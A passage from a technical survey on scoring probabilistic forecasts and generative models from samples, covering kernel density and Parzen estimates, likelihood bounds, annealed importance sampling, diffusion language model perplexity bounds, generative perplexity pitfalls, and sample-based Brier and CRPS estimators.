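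| Empirical distribution | Not available, since it has no density | Any forecast with a finite mean | Any forecast with a finite, positive variance |
| Kernel density estimate | As for the mixture, with further conditions on kernel, bandwidth and chain | Under the same conditions as for the log score | Not in general |
| Gaussian fit | Only if the forecast is normal | Only if the forecast is normal | Any forecast with a finite, positive variance |

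All of these results also assume that the chain has settled into its long-run distribution and explores all of it. The contrast between the log score and the CRPS comes mainly from the tails. Cumulative probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a poorly sampled tail can change them only slightly, whereas a log ratio of densities has no limit. Krüger and colleagues suspect that the mixture of parameters is consistent for the log score under weaker conditions than they could prove. They also note that numerical work often cuts off the extreme tails anyway, so requiring a bounded range is less restrictive than it looks. The extra conditions for the kernel estimate are a more serious obstacle because they concern how strongly successive draws depend on each other, which practitioners can rarely check.

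### Fifty parameter draws against 20,000 samples

Consistency describes the limit of infinitely many draws, so they also ran a simulation to test the methods with realistic numbers of draws. They built an artificial chain whose exact forecast distribution they knew, a Student t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom (slightly heavier tails than a normal). They generated 1,000 replicates of the chain and measured how far each approximation was from the exact distribution.

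Under the log score, the mixture of parameters with 50 draws had a lower median divergence than the kernel estimate with 20,000 samples. Under the CRPS, it needed 150 draws to do the same. The kernel estimate's log-score divergence also varied a lot between replicates, even with large samples. The Gaussian fit stopped improving before it reached the true distribution, as the theory predicts. Chains with weaker or stronger dependence gave similar results.

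The gap is so large because a parameter draw carries much more information than an outcome sample. In this simulation, each parameter draw is a standard deviation, which defines a complete normal curve, including the tails. Averaging fifty such curves closely approximates the exact density everywhere. An outcome sample is a single point, which provides information about the density only within about one bandwidth of itself.

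Their second test used real data on quarterly growth in US gross domestic product. The model predicts growth from the previous quarter's growth, with an error variance that switches between a calm and a volatile state. They made 74 one-quarter-ahead forecasts, from the second quarter of 1996 to the third quarter of 2014, and repeated everything with 16 chains that differed only in their random seeds. Each chain kept 40,000 draws after discarding the first 10,000. Nobody knows the exact forecast distribution here, so the test shows how much the average score depends on the seed. The average score for the mixture of parameters varied least between seeds at every chain length, under both rules, and tended to be the best. The kernel estimate did poorly with short chains, and its average score then differed substantially between seeds. An evaluator who ran two models once each could therefore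 mistake a difference between seeds for a difference between models. For the CRPS, smoothing was worse than using the empirical distribution.

These results make a strong case for the mixture of parameters, but it is not exact either. The log of an average over m draws is biased low, as it is with counted matches. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) bounds this bias at order 1/m under a condition that limits how much the densities vary between draws. The bound is of little use when they vary wildly. Agrawal and Domke (2025), in *Understanding the difficulties of posterior predictive estimation*, report cases in which the estimate was off by hundreds of points even with a million draws. They trace the problem to test data that differ from the training data, models with many unknown quantities, and test sets that are large relative to the training set. In such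 cases a few very rare parameter values account for nearly all of the average, and the chain may never visit them. Agrawal and Domke explore a partial remedy, which draws parameters from a distribution trained to find those values and then reweights them, but an evaluator who has only a list of draws cannot use it.

### A Gaussian fit uses a different scoring rule

Meteorologists and economists often fit a normal distribution to the samples and report its log score. If μ̂ and σ̂² are the samples' mean and variance, the log loss is

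½ log 2π + ½ [log σ̂² + (y − μ̂)²/σ̂²]

The expression in square brackets is the *Dawid-Sebastiani score* (lower is better), which Philip Dawid and Paola Sebastiani proposed in 1999. The evaluator is in effect using this score, because halving it and adding a constant doesn't change how forecasts rank. With plenty of samples the score is proper, so unlike the fixed kernel it gives an honest forecaster no reason to change the forecast. But it is not strictly proper, because every forecast with the right mean and variance gets the same best expected score.

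A Gaussian fit can lose a lot of information. Suppose a storm will pass about 100 kilometres north or south of a town, with equal probability. One model correctly forecasts this as two narrow normal peaks, each with a standard deviation of 10 kilometres. Another forecasts a broad normal distribution centred on the town, with the same overall variance. Measured in units of 100 kilometres, the two-peaked model has an expected log score of about 0.19 and the broad one −1.42. After a Gaussian fit both get −1.42, even though the broad model gives its highest density to a direct hit, which almost never happens. Krüger and colleagues think the Gaussian fit may still be acceptable in practice if researchers know which rule they are using. That seems right for quantities like monthly average temperature. For anything with two plausible regimes or a heavy tail, the fit may remove the differences that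 matter.

Fitting a density to a small sample also raises the expected log loss. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson, 2014) derives the expected loss when the samples are independent draws from a normal distribution. If that distribution is exactly right, the fit adds 0.56 to the expected loss with 5 samples, 0.15 with 10 and 0.02 with 50. The formula also implies that the forecaster can lower the expected loss by exaggerating the uncertainty. With m samples, the best variance to sample from is (m − 1)/(m − 3) times the true variance, or double when m = 5. A fixed kernel, by contrast, favours forecasts that are too narrow.

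The number of samples can decide which model scores better. Siegert and colleagues compared seasonal forecasts of European summer temperatures for 1981 to 2010, made with a physical model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with a "climatological" forecast, a collection of temperatures from other years. On the uncorrected score, 29 past temperatures did better than 10 runs of the physical model. When they added an error of a quarter of a standard deviation to the physical model's forecasts, a set of more than twenty degraded runs scored better than a set of fewer than ten original runs.

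Their correction multiplies the squared-error term (y − μ̂)²/σ̂² by (m − 3)/(m − 1) and subtracts a constant that depends only on m. When the samples are normal and m is at least 4, this gives an unbiased estimator of the score for infinitely many samples. With the correction, the physical model scored better than climatology at every sample size. For skewed, heavy-tailed or two-peaked samples, the correction removes much of the bias but not all of it. Leutbecher and Baran (2024), in *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score*, extended the formula to several quantities at once and tested it on real weather forecasts with 8 to 100 runs. The uncorrected loss fell considerably as runs were added, while the corrected loss stayed nearly the same.

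Evaluators should correct the score for small-sample bias if they want to know which simulator is better. But if they will act on a normal curve fitted to ten runs, they should use the uncorrected score, because the error from having only ten runs is part of the forecast. The CRPS has a similar bias, but its correction is simpler and does not need the normal assumption.

### Software defaults and newer corrections

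An evaluator can easily use a kernel estimate without choosing to, because scoring software may apply one automatically. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018) describe an R package that computes the log score of a sample using a normal kernel and a standard automatic bandwidth, but computes the CRPS from the empirical distribution. They warn that the kernel estimate can be fragile when the outcome falls in the tails.

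Their examples show how large the error is in easy cases. For 10,000 samples from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 3, the package returned log losses of 2.29, 2.10 and 2.04 for outcomes of 0, 1 and 2. The exact values are 2.24, 2.07 and 2.02. For GDP growth in the four quarters of 2014, with 20,000 draws, the kernel estimate and the mixture of parameters differed by 0.01 to 0.04. The largest difference came in the first quarter, when the outcome was furthest from the model's forecast. Errors of this size do not matter if one model is far better than another, but they could reverse a close comparison.

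Several methods try to improve the bandwidth or keep the density in the tails from being too low. Weather researchers often fit the kernel to past performance. In *Multi-model Cross Pollination in Time* (2016), the forecast density is a weighted average of a kernel estimate and the long-run distribution of past observations. The method shifts the samples to remove systematic error, and it chooses the shift, bandwidth and weight together to give the best log score on earlier forecasts. The long-run distribution sets a minimum for the density. If it has a weight of 5% and a density of 0.01 at the outcome, the log score cannot fall below log 0.0005, or −7.6. *Parameter Estimation Through Ignorance* (2012) says that comparing models without this blending is not fair. However, the evaluator then grades the model together with a correction fitted to its past errors. That suits a forecasting service,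 which would make the same correction, but it can hide the overconfidence that a safety evaluator may be looking for.

Liang and Du (2026), in *Amortized Bandwidth Learning for Kernel Density Estimation under Logarithmic Score*, trained a small neural network to choose the bandwidth. The network takes the number of samples and their mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are), and it is trained to minimize the log loss. For normal data they used a simpler version that depends only on the number of samples and their standard deviation. They tested it on 30,000 sets of samples at each sample size, and it beat Silverman's rule and two other standard methods at every size they showed, with a clear advantage up to at least 50 samples. The advantage was larger on a mix of ten types of distribution, including skewed and multi-peaked ones.

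Liang and Du think the older rules did poorly because a few samples sometimes land close together by chance. The rule then picks a tiny bandwidth, and an ordinary outcome outside the cluster gets almost no density. Training on the log loss has the opposite problem, since rare outcomes far from the rest push the learned bandwidth towards too much smoothing. Liang and Du deal with this by restricting both the true density and the estimate to a fixed interval and rescaling them. An evaluator who copies this step needs to set the interval before seeing the outcomes and decide how to handle outcomes outside it. Even with a better bandwidth, honest forecasts may not win, because the estimate still adds some spread.

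*SD-KDE* (2025) reduces the smoothing bias by moving each sample towards the peaks before smoothing. Each sample moves by h²/2 times the slope of the log density at that point. In the earlier example with h = 0.5, the slope at x is −x, so each sample moves to 0.875x. The smoothed variance is then 0.766 + 0.25 = 1.016 instead of 1.25, which removes most of the honest forecaster's handicap. But the evaluator has to know or estimate the slope, and a modeller who can supply it exactly can often supply the density too.

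None of these methods works if the forecast puts positive probability on a single value, such as zero deaths or zero rainfall. The forecast then has no density at that value, and the height of the estimate there depends almost entirely on the bandwidth. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a forecasting contest on armed conflict that sorted samples into bins for this reason.

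### What to ask the modeller for

Ideally, the modeller provides a function that returns the log density at any value, and fixes it before the outcome is known. A single number reported afterwards is much weaker evidence, because a modeller could double every reported density and gain log 2, or 0.69, per forecast undetected. With the whole function, the evaluator can integrate the density numerically and check that the total is one.

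For a Bayesian model, the parameter draws and the formula for p(y | θ) serve the same purpose. In the GDP model, each draw can be stored as the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, so a thousand draws take only two thousand numbers. The evaluator computes the density at the outcome for each draw, averages the densities and takes the logarithm of the average. The order matters because densities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11 average to 0.06, which gives a log score of −2.81, while averaging their logarithms would give −3.04. *Computing the posterior predictive distribution*, in the manual for the Bayesian modelling language Stan, gives a version of the calculation that stays accurate when the densities are too small for a computer to store.

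Some simulators produce one number per run and have no such formula. Their developers can still specify, in advance, a distribution for the error around each run. The average of those distributions has the same form as a kernel estimate, but the kernel width is part of the forecast. The developers are therefore responsible for the width, and honest developers have no reason to distort the samples.

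Quantiles are not a good substitute. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) considers forecasts of 23 quantiles and fills in the tails beyond the outermost ones with either a normal or a Cauchy distribution. This choice can greatly change the log score when the outcome falls in a tail, and the quantiles provide no basis for choosing between the two distributions.

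If the modeller can release only samples, the evaluator should ask for all of them. Many modellers keep every tenth draw of a chain to save space. Krüger and colleagues found that keeping 4,000 of 40,000 draws this way reduces accuracy a little for the mixture of parameters but a great deal for methods based on outcome samples.

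## Generative models in many dimensions: density estimates and likelihood bounds

An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so each outcome is 784 numbers. For several years, researchers graded models of such images by the logarithm of a kernel density estimate at images outside the training set. They called this a *Parzen window estimate*. The log scores below are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm, and higher is better, unlike with perplexity.

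*A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) traces the practice to a 2009 report by Breuleux and colleagues, who advised drawing at least as many samples as the training set has images. Later papers, including the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), usually drew only 10,000. A GAN trains an image generator against a second network that learns to distinguish the generator's output from real images. The generator turns random noise into an image but does not output a density, so researchers had few alternatives.

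### The k-means counterexample

Theis and colleagues first tested the Parzen estimate on a multivariate normal distribution fitted to patches of 6 by 6 pixels from small photographs. They could compute this model's exact log-likelihood, and the Parzen estimate stayed far from it even with a very large number of samples. They concluded that getting close would take an infeasible number.

A badly biased estimate could still rank models correctly, so they also looked at the rankings on MNIST. These are some of the scores:

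| Source of the samples | Parzen window estimate |
|---|---|
| k-means centroids | 313 |
| Moment matching network with autoencoder | 282 |
| Real training images | 243 |
| GAN | 225 |
| Diffusion model | 220 |
| Deep belief network | 138 |

Real images are samples from the true distribution, so no model should score higher than they do by more than chance, but two models did. Theis and colleagues built the highest-scoring one to exploit the method. They used k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into groups and represents each group by its average, to reduce the training set to 10,000 average images. The model picks one of these at random. It can't produce any other image, so it gives new images zero probability, and its true log-likelihood is minus infinity.

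### Why more dimensions make it worse

Smoothing each dimension slightly worsens an honest forecaster's expected log score. In the earlier example with a standard normal forecast and a bandwidth of 0.5, the loss was 0.012 nats per outcome. For an image with 784 independent pixels of that kind, it would be about 9 nats.

The larger problem is the number of samples needed. With the same independent pixels and the same bandwidth, a standard error as large as the smoothed density itself is a very modest target, but reaching it at a typical outcome takes about 2.4ⁿ samples for n pixels. Two samples are enough for one pixel, but 36 pixels need about 35 trillion and 784 pixels need about 10²⁹⁵. Neighbouring pixels in real images resemble each other, which makes the problem easier, but the result for 6-by-6 patches suggests that it doesn't make it easy enough.

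So with a feasible number of samples, almost none lie near a new image. The evaluator can raise the score by widening the bumps until they reach the image, but wide bumps favour samples from the middle of the distribution. If each of d pixels has a variance of 1, the squared distance between two independent images averages 2d, while the squared distance from an image to the overall mean averages only d. Averaging removes much of the individual variation from a centroid, so it tends to be closer to a new image than another real image is. The Parzen score depends only on these distances. The same effect let a forecaster who always submitted zero beat an honest one when the bandwidth was 1.

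### A lower bound on the likelihood

Some generative models give partial access to their likelihood. A *latent-variable model* first draws a hidden quantity z from a simple distribution p(z), called the prior, and then draws the outcome x from p(x | z). In a variational autoencoder (VAE), for example, z might be a list of 50 numbers, and a neural network called the decoder turns it into an image. The evaluator can compute p(x | z) for any z, but the likelihood is

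p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x | z) dz

and nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network.

To get a bound, choose any distribution q(z) that is easy to sample, and multiply and divide by it inside the integral:

log p(x) = log ∫ q(z) [p(x, z)/q(z)] dz ≥ ∫ q(z) log [p(x, z)/q(z)] dz

The inequality holds because the logarithm curves downwards, so the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. The right-hand side is the *variational lower bound*, also known as the evidence lower bound or ELBO. Since p(x, z) = p(x) p(z | x), the bound falls short of log p(x) by exactly

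∫ q(z) log [q(z)/p(z | x)] dz

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between q and the *posterior*, the distribution of z given the observed x. The bound is exact only if q equals the posterior.

Suppose z is a fair coin toss, and the model gives the outcome a probability of 0.08 after heads and 0.02 after tails. The likelihood is 0.05, and its log is −2.996. If q is also a fair coin, the bound is the average of log 0.08 and log 0.02, which is −3.219. The gap of 0.223 disappears if q gives heads its posterior probability of 0.8.

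A routine step in scoring image models relies on the same inequality. Pixels usually take whole-number values from 0 to 255, so a model can raise its score by placing narrow spikes of density on those values, as in the 2005 machine-learning contest. Theis and colleagues describe the standard remedy of adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel. The log density of the noisy image, averaged over the noise, is then a lower bound on the log probability of the original discrete image.

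The variational bound gets tighter if the evaluator draws several values of z and averages the ratios p(x, z)/q(z) before taking the logarithm. In the coin example, the expected value of this *importance-weighted bound* is −3.107 with two draws, which halves the gap. More draws never loosen the bound on average, and under mild conditions it converges to log p(x), but convergence can be slow. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) gives an example of two programs that describe the same statistical model and so have the same true log-likelihood. One program's bound had essentially converged with 500 draws, while the other's was still 0.81 nats short with 2,000.

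### Annealed importance sampling

These bounds need a good q, and a GAN doesn't come with one. The evaluator could draw z from the prior and average p(x | z), which is an unbiased estimator of p(x), but almost no draw from the prior produces anything like the particular image x. *Annealed importance sampling*, which Radford Neal published in 2001, moves from the prior to the posterior in many small steps:

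1. Draw z from the prior and set a weight w to 1.
2. Raise a power β from 0 to 1 in small increments. At each increment, multiply w by p(x | z) raised to the amount by which β grew.
3. After each multiplication, move z with a random step that leaves the distribution proportional to p(z) p(x | z)^β unchanged.
4. When β reaches 1, record w. Average the weights from several runs and take the logarithm.

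The average weight is an unbiased estimator of p(x), so its logarithm underestimates log p(x) on average. A single estimate can be too high, but the chance that it exceeds log p(x) by more than b nats is below e⁻ᵇ, which is less than 1% for 5 nats.

Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, used annealed importance sampling to measure the error of Parzen estimates. They added a normal distribution of fixed width around each generator's output, because a GAN alone has no usable density. With that addition, the Parzen estimate is the special case in which β jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step. Both methods therefore estimate the same quantity, and both estimates tend to be too low, so the higher one is very probably more accurate.

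They also checked the accuracy of annealed importance sampling. If an evaluator generates an image from the model, the z that produced it is an exact draw from the posterior. Running the procedure backwards from that z tends to overestimate log p(x), while running it forwards tends to underestimate it, so on average the two estimates bracket the true value. The gap between them was about 1.5 nats or less for five of their six models and about 10 for the sixth, GAN-50. This check works only on simulated images, so they had no such guarantee for real ones, although earlier work had found that the method behaves similarly on both.

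The six models were VAEs, GANs and moment matching networks (generators trained to match statistics of the data), each with 10 or 50 hidden variables. Wu and colleagues scored them on 1,000 MNIST test images, using a million samples for the Parzen estimate, 200,000 draws for the importance-weighted bound and 10,000 increments for annealed importance sampling. The three methods took similar computing time.

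| Model | Annealed importance sampling | Parzen window | Importance-weighted bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-50 | 991 | 351 | 826 |
| VAE-10 | 705 | 409 | 486 |
| GAN-50 | 627 | 300 | n/a |
| Moment matching-50 | 593 | 277 | n/a |
| Moment matching-10 | 347 | 263 | n/a |
| GAN-10 | 329 | 260 | n/a |

The Parzen estimate ranked VAE-10 above VAE-50, although VAE-50 was nearly 300 nats better. It also shrank the improvement from the smaller to the larger moment matching network from 247 nats to about 15. Wu and colleagues could not tell samples from GAN-10 and GAN-50 apart by eye either, even though the two models' scores differed by about 300 nats.

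The importance-weighted bound ranked the two VAEs correctly, but it was too low by 165 nats for one and 219 for the other. A VAE takes q from a second network, the encoder, and a poor encoder lowers the bound even if the model is good. As VAE-50 trained, the bound on test images began to fall after 200 passes through the data, while the annealed estimate held steady. Someone who tracked only the bound would have concluded that the generator was overfitting, although the problem was mostly in the encoder.

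### Models known up to a constant

Annealed importance sampling can also estimate the normalising constant Z of an unnormalised density f, but the error is then in the opposite direction. The log score is log f(y) − log Z, and the estimate of log Z tends to be too low, so the score tends to be too high. A model can therefore score better because its density is hard to normalise.

The Hyvärinen score, which does not need Z, extends to several dimensions as

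Σ [ ∂² log f/∂yᵢ² + ½ (∂ log f/∂yᵢ)² ], summed over the coordinates i,

and lower values are better. For the one-dimensional f(y) = exp(−y²/2σ²), this gives −1/σ² + y²/(2σ⁴). If the outcomes come from a standard normal distribution, the average is −1/σ² + 1/(2σ⁴), which is lowest at σ = 1, the correct value. At no point does the evaluator need to know that Z = σ√(2π).

This score's weakness is that it depends only on the shape of log f right around the outcome. In the earlier example, a storm passes either north or south of a town with equal probability. A model that puts 90% of its probability on the northern path gets nearly the same Hyvärinen score as one that correctly splits it evenly, because near each path the two log densities differ only by a constant. Their expected log scores, though, differ by 0.51. The Hyvärinen score also needs derivatives, so in this form it can't grade text.

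### When one model reports a bound and the other an exact value

Suppose a language model that generates text from left to right has an exact log loss of 3.00 nats per token, and for a second model we know only that the loss is at most 3.10. The second model's true loss could be 3.09 or 2.90. An evaluator who treats 3.10 as its loss penalizes it for the slack in the bound, and the size of that slack is unknown.

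The comparison can show only that the rival is better, not that it is worse. If the rival's upper limit were 2.95, the rival would certainly be better, provided that both models were scored on the same text and tokens and that the sampling error in the bound was small. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) state this rule for language models in *Open CDLM* and prove that comparing two bounds supports no such conclusion. Using the same evaluation code for both models does not help, because the slack in each bound depends on that model's posterior. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so slack of 0.1 nats per token raises the reported perplexity by about 10.5%.

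### Perplexity bounds for diffusion language models

This comparison has become a practical problem with *diffusion language models*. The most common type, the masked diffusion model, starts with a row of blanks and fills them in any order, often several at a time. Its developers usually want to compare it with an ordinary left-to-right model, whose perplexity can be computed exactly.

*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute the standard bound. The evaluator draws a masking rate t between 0 and 1 and hides each token of a real text with probability t. The network assigns a probability to the correct token in each blank. The evaluator adds up the logs of these probabilities, divides by t, and averages over many random draws. The average is a lower bound on the log probability of the text, so the perplexity calculated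 from it is an upper bound on the model's true perplexity.

The slack comes from the hidden variable, which is the order in which the model fills the blanks. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives it a probability of 0.08 if it starts with the left token and 0.02 if it starts with the right one, the same numbers as in the coin example. If the order is random, the text has a probability of 0.05, whose log is −2.996, but the bound is the average of the two logs, −3.219. A perfectly trained network would give the text the same probability in every order, and the slack would be zero. Real networks give different probabilities in different orders, and a text of 1,024 tokens has too many orders to enumerate.

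Estimates of the bound are also noisy. In *Esoteric Language Models*, Sahoo, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated it 100 times for one text. With ten random maskings per estimate, the standard deviation was 0.56 nats per token around a mean of 3.25. Following a single random order through the tokens from start to finish reduced the standard deviation to 0.03, but for most masked models this takes one pass of the network per token.

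Three groups have measured how loose the bound is. Sahoo and colleagues applied importance weighting to a masked model called MDLM, averaging the probability of each text over 1,000 random orders. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, observed that leading masked models fill blanks by a fixed rule, such as starting with the blank where the network is most confident, rather than at random. Only one order is then possible for a given text, so the evaluator can compute the exact likelihood by replaying the rule, inserting the true tokens and adding up their log probabilities. Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues (2026), in *TUBE*, studied models that generate blocks of tokens from left to right but use a random order within each block. A block of four tokens has only 24 orders, so they could try them all.

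| Model and test text | Usual perplexity bound | Better value | Left-to-right model | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, news sentences | 31.78 | 26.82 (random order) | 22.83 | Sahoo and colleagues |
| MDLM, news sentences | 31.78 | 29.03 (most confident first) | 22.83 | Turok and colleagues |
| MDLM, web pages | 22.98 | 21.86 (most confident first) | 17.54 | Turok and colleagues |
| Blocks of four, web pages | 21.36 | 18.46 (random order) | 17.54 | Ivanov and colleagues |

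On news sentences, the bound accounted for more than half of MDLM's apparent deficit against the left-to-right model, and about three quarters of the block model's. The value of 26.82 is still an upper limit, since it uses only 1,000 orders. Sahoo and colleagues found a much smaller gap on web pages with a related model, 30.06 against 29.31, and think this is probably because the texts are longer. The gap may also be smaller because 1,000 orders are too few for texts of 1,024 tokens, which would make the 29.31 figure loose too.

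The first two rows show that a masked model's likelihood depends on the order in which it fills in blanks. Always filling in the blank where the model is most confident defines a different distribution over texts than filling in blanks at random, and here the random order gives real text more probability. The evaluator should score the procedure the developer uses to generate text, but the standard bound applies to random order even when the developer uses another order.

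Small differences in loss can produce large differences in estimates of the training computation a model needs. Earlier research had concluded that masked models need about 16 times as much training computation as left-to-right models to reach the same loss. When Turok and colleagues rescored the same trained models exactly, the factor fell to about 9. At the largest training budget, the loss changed by only 0.07 nats per token, from 2.90 to 2.83, but loss falls so slowly with computation that this was enough to lower the factor. They used a left-to-right filling order for the exact scores, so part of the drop comes from the change of order rather than from looseness in the bound.

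Ivanov and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the log-likelihood, so that an evaluator can bracket the truth. It uses the fact that the logarithm lies below each of its tangents: for any positive guess b,

log p ≤ log b + (p − b)/b

The right-hand side contains p, not its logarithm, so the evaluator can plug in an unbiased estimate of p without biasing the bound. In the coin example, a guess of 0.04 gives −2.969, just above the true −2.996. The two bounds together put the perplexity between 18.67 and 19.24 for blocks of eight tokens and between 18.47 and 19.30 for blocks of sixteen. The left-to-right model's perplexity of 17.54 is below both ranges, so that model does fit the text better. The method needs a guess fairly close to p, which is hard to find when a model fills in hundreds of tokens in random order without blocks.

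*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) calls the bound an empirically tight and practically effective surrogate for the likelihood. It may well be good enough for training, but it is not good enough for comparisons with left-to-right models. On the news sentences, the slack was about 0.17 nats per token, slightly more than the remaining difference between the models.

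Continuous diffusion models add noise to numerical representations of text instead of masking tokens. Jiang and colleagues point out that changing the noise level used in the evaluation can lower such a model's reported perplexity even though the model has not changed. Importance weighting can also give wrong results for these models if the evaluator has only noisy estimates of the log weights. Exponentiating the estimates turns symmetric noise into an upward bias, so the bound can appear to tighten with more draws when it was already exact, and the reported likelihood can exceed the true one.

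### Generative perplexity

Partly because these bounds are hard to compare, many researchers instead score the text that a diffusion model generates. They compute its perplexity under an older left-to-right model, usually GPT-2 Large, and call this *generative perplexity*. Franca and Tong (2026) explain in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that this reverses the roles of model and data. Ordinary perplexity measures how much probability the model gives to real text, but here GPT-2 assigns the probability and the model supplies the text.

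Write P for the distribution of real text, G for the model under test, R for the scoring model and L for the length of the text in tokens. Both measures split into entropy and divergence, as the expected log loss does:

log perplexity = (1/L) [ entropy of P + divergence of G from P ]

log generative perplexity = (1/L) [ entropy of G + divergence of R from G ]

Unlike the entropy of P, the entropy of G depends on the model, so a model can improve its generative perplexity by producing less varied text. A generator that always outputs the one text to which R assigns the highest probability gets the best possible score, and a generator that reproduced R perfectly would do worse. As with Parzen windows, a model that matches P exactly can score worse than one that does not, even with unlimited samples.

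Researchers usually guard against repetition by also reporting *unigram entropy*, which measures how evenly each sample spreads its tokens over the vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues showed that this helps little. A set of 512 real web texts had a generative perplexity of 15.14 and an average unigram entropy of 5.44. When they replaced the set with 512 copies of a single passage, generative perplexity improved to 6.43, and entropy rose to 5.74 because the passage had a varied vocabulary. Franca and Tong cycled through the 400 most common tokens in a fixed order, which requires no training and produces nonsense. The resulting text had better generative perplexity (19.6 against 20.7) and higher entropy than text from Plaid, a diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters.

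This failure can occur with any two scores that grade texts one at a time and average the grades. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that a generator with at most two different outputs can achieve any optimal trade-off between two such scores. To detect this kind of collapse, an evaluator has to compare samples with each other or with a collection of real texts.

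Researchers have also run into the problem by accident. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that masked models seemed to overtake left-to-right models on generative perplexity at around 2,000 sampling steps, but with consistently lower entropy. The cause was rounding error. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that 32-bit arithmetic in the sampling step had the same effect as lowering the temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often.

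Deliberate temperature changes matter just as much. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) compared three diffusion models in *Generative Frontiers* and could reverse their ranking with small temperature changes, none of which produced obviously degenerate text. They recommend running each model at many temperatures and comparing generative perplexity at matched entropy. This avoids choosing a single temperature arbitrarily, but it assumes that unigram entropy ranks models by the true variety of their output, and the 512 copies are a counterexample.

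Turok and colleagues compared the measures with the judgments of another language model, Claude Sonnet 5. They generated text with several filling rules and had the judge pick the better of two samples without being told their source. In the 14 comparisons with a clear winner, exact perplexity on real text matched the judge's choice every time, and generative perplexity matched it eight times. All six mismatches came from a small model with 110 million parameters. That model's text was most repetitive when it filled in several tokens at once from left to right. This rule scored best on generative perplexity, but the judge ranked it worst. With an 8-billion-parameter model, generative perplexity matched the judge's choice in all seven clear cases, so it can still be useful when no rule causes a collapse.

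The measure is still in common use. *RangeSWA* (2026), a paper on generating longer texts, reports it with GPT-2 Large as the scorer. For one of its models, the paper marks results with an entropy below 5 and excludes them when highlighting the best values. It also counts repeated four-word sequences. These checks detect repetition within a text, but not a model that keeps producing the same text.

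A good likelihood does not guarantee good samples either. Theis and colleagues imagine a model that samples from a good distribution 1% of the time and produces noise otherwise. Its log-likelihood for a whole image is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, lower than that of the good distribution alone. Spread over a text of 1,024 tokens, the same loss would raise a perplexity of 17.54 to only about 17.62, although 99 of every 100 samples would be gibberish. Evaluators who care about the generated text therefore have good reason to look at samples, but they need a score that compares those samples with real text. A model that already matches the real distribution should not be able to improve its score by producing less varied text. BrierLM, a version of the Brier score for language models, meets both requirements and needs only samples.

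## Scoring rules that samples can estimate without bias

An evaluator who has only samples can also replace the log score instead of approximating it. The simplest alternative is the Brier score, which is 2P(y) − Σ P(x)² in the form where higher is better. P(y) is the chance that one draw from the model matches the outcome y, and Σ P(x)² is the chance that two independent draws match each other, since both equal x with probability P(x)². The evaluator can observe both events by sampling. The log score cannot be written in terms of such chances for any fixed number of draws.

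### Two draws for the Brier score

Let x₁ and x₂ be two independent draws from the model, and let I(…) equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

I(x₁ = y) + I(x₂ = y) − I(x₁ = x₂)

The first two terms each have expected value P(y) and the last has expected value Σ P(x)², so the expected value of the whole expression is exactly the Brier score, even if the model assigns the outcome zero probability.

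In the power-cut example, forecaster B gave probabilities of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20 to zero, one, two and three cuts, and no cuts occurred. Two draws from B can turn out in four ways:

| The two draws | Estimate | Chance under B |
|---|---|---|
| Both are zero | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0.1225 |
| One is zero | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.4550 |
| Both are the same wrong number | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.1425 |
| They are different wrong numbers | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.2800 |

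The average is 0.1225 + 0.4550 − 0.1425 = 0.435, which is B's Brier score (0.44 after rounding). A single estimate is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.73 here, but the mean over 1,000 such cases has a standard error of only 0.023.

The evaluator can use all m draws by taking twice the share that match the outcome and subtracting the share of pairs that match each other, excluding pairs of a draw with itself. Squaring the observed frequencies instead would include those pairs and make the estimate too low by (1 − Σ P(x)²)/m on average. This error is larger for forecasters who spread their probability more widely. With ten draws, it averages 0.074 for B and 0.048 for forecaster A, who used only two of the four numbers.

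### The CRPS and its small-sample error

The CRPS (lower is better) also needs only two draws, X and X′:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The plain sample version replaces both averages with sums over the m samples:

(1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

This formula gives exactly the CRPS of a forecast that puts probability 1/m on each sample. But of the m² terms in the double sum, the m that compare a sample with itself are always zero. These zeros make the average distance between samples too small by a factor of (m − 1)/m. The formula subtracts half this distance, so the score is too high.

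Leutbecher (2017), in *Ensemble size*, works out the size of the error for a perfect forecast. The outcome then behaves like one more draw from the forecast, so E|X − y| and E|X − X′| are the same number D, and the true CRPS is D/2. The plain version averages

D − D(m − 1)/(2m) = (D/2)(1 + 1/m)

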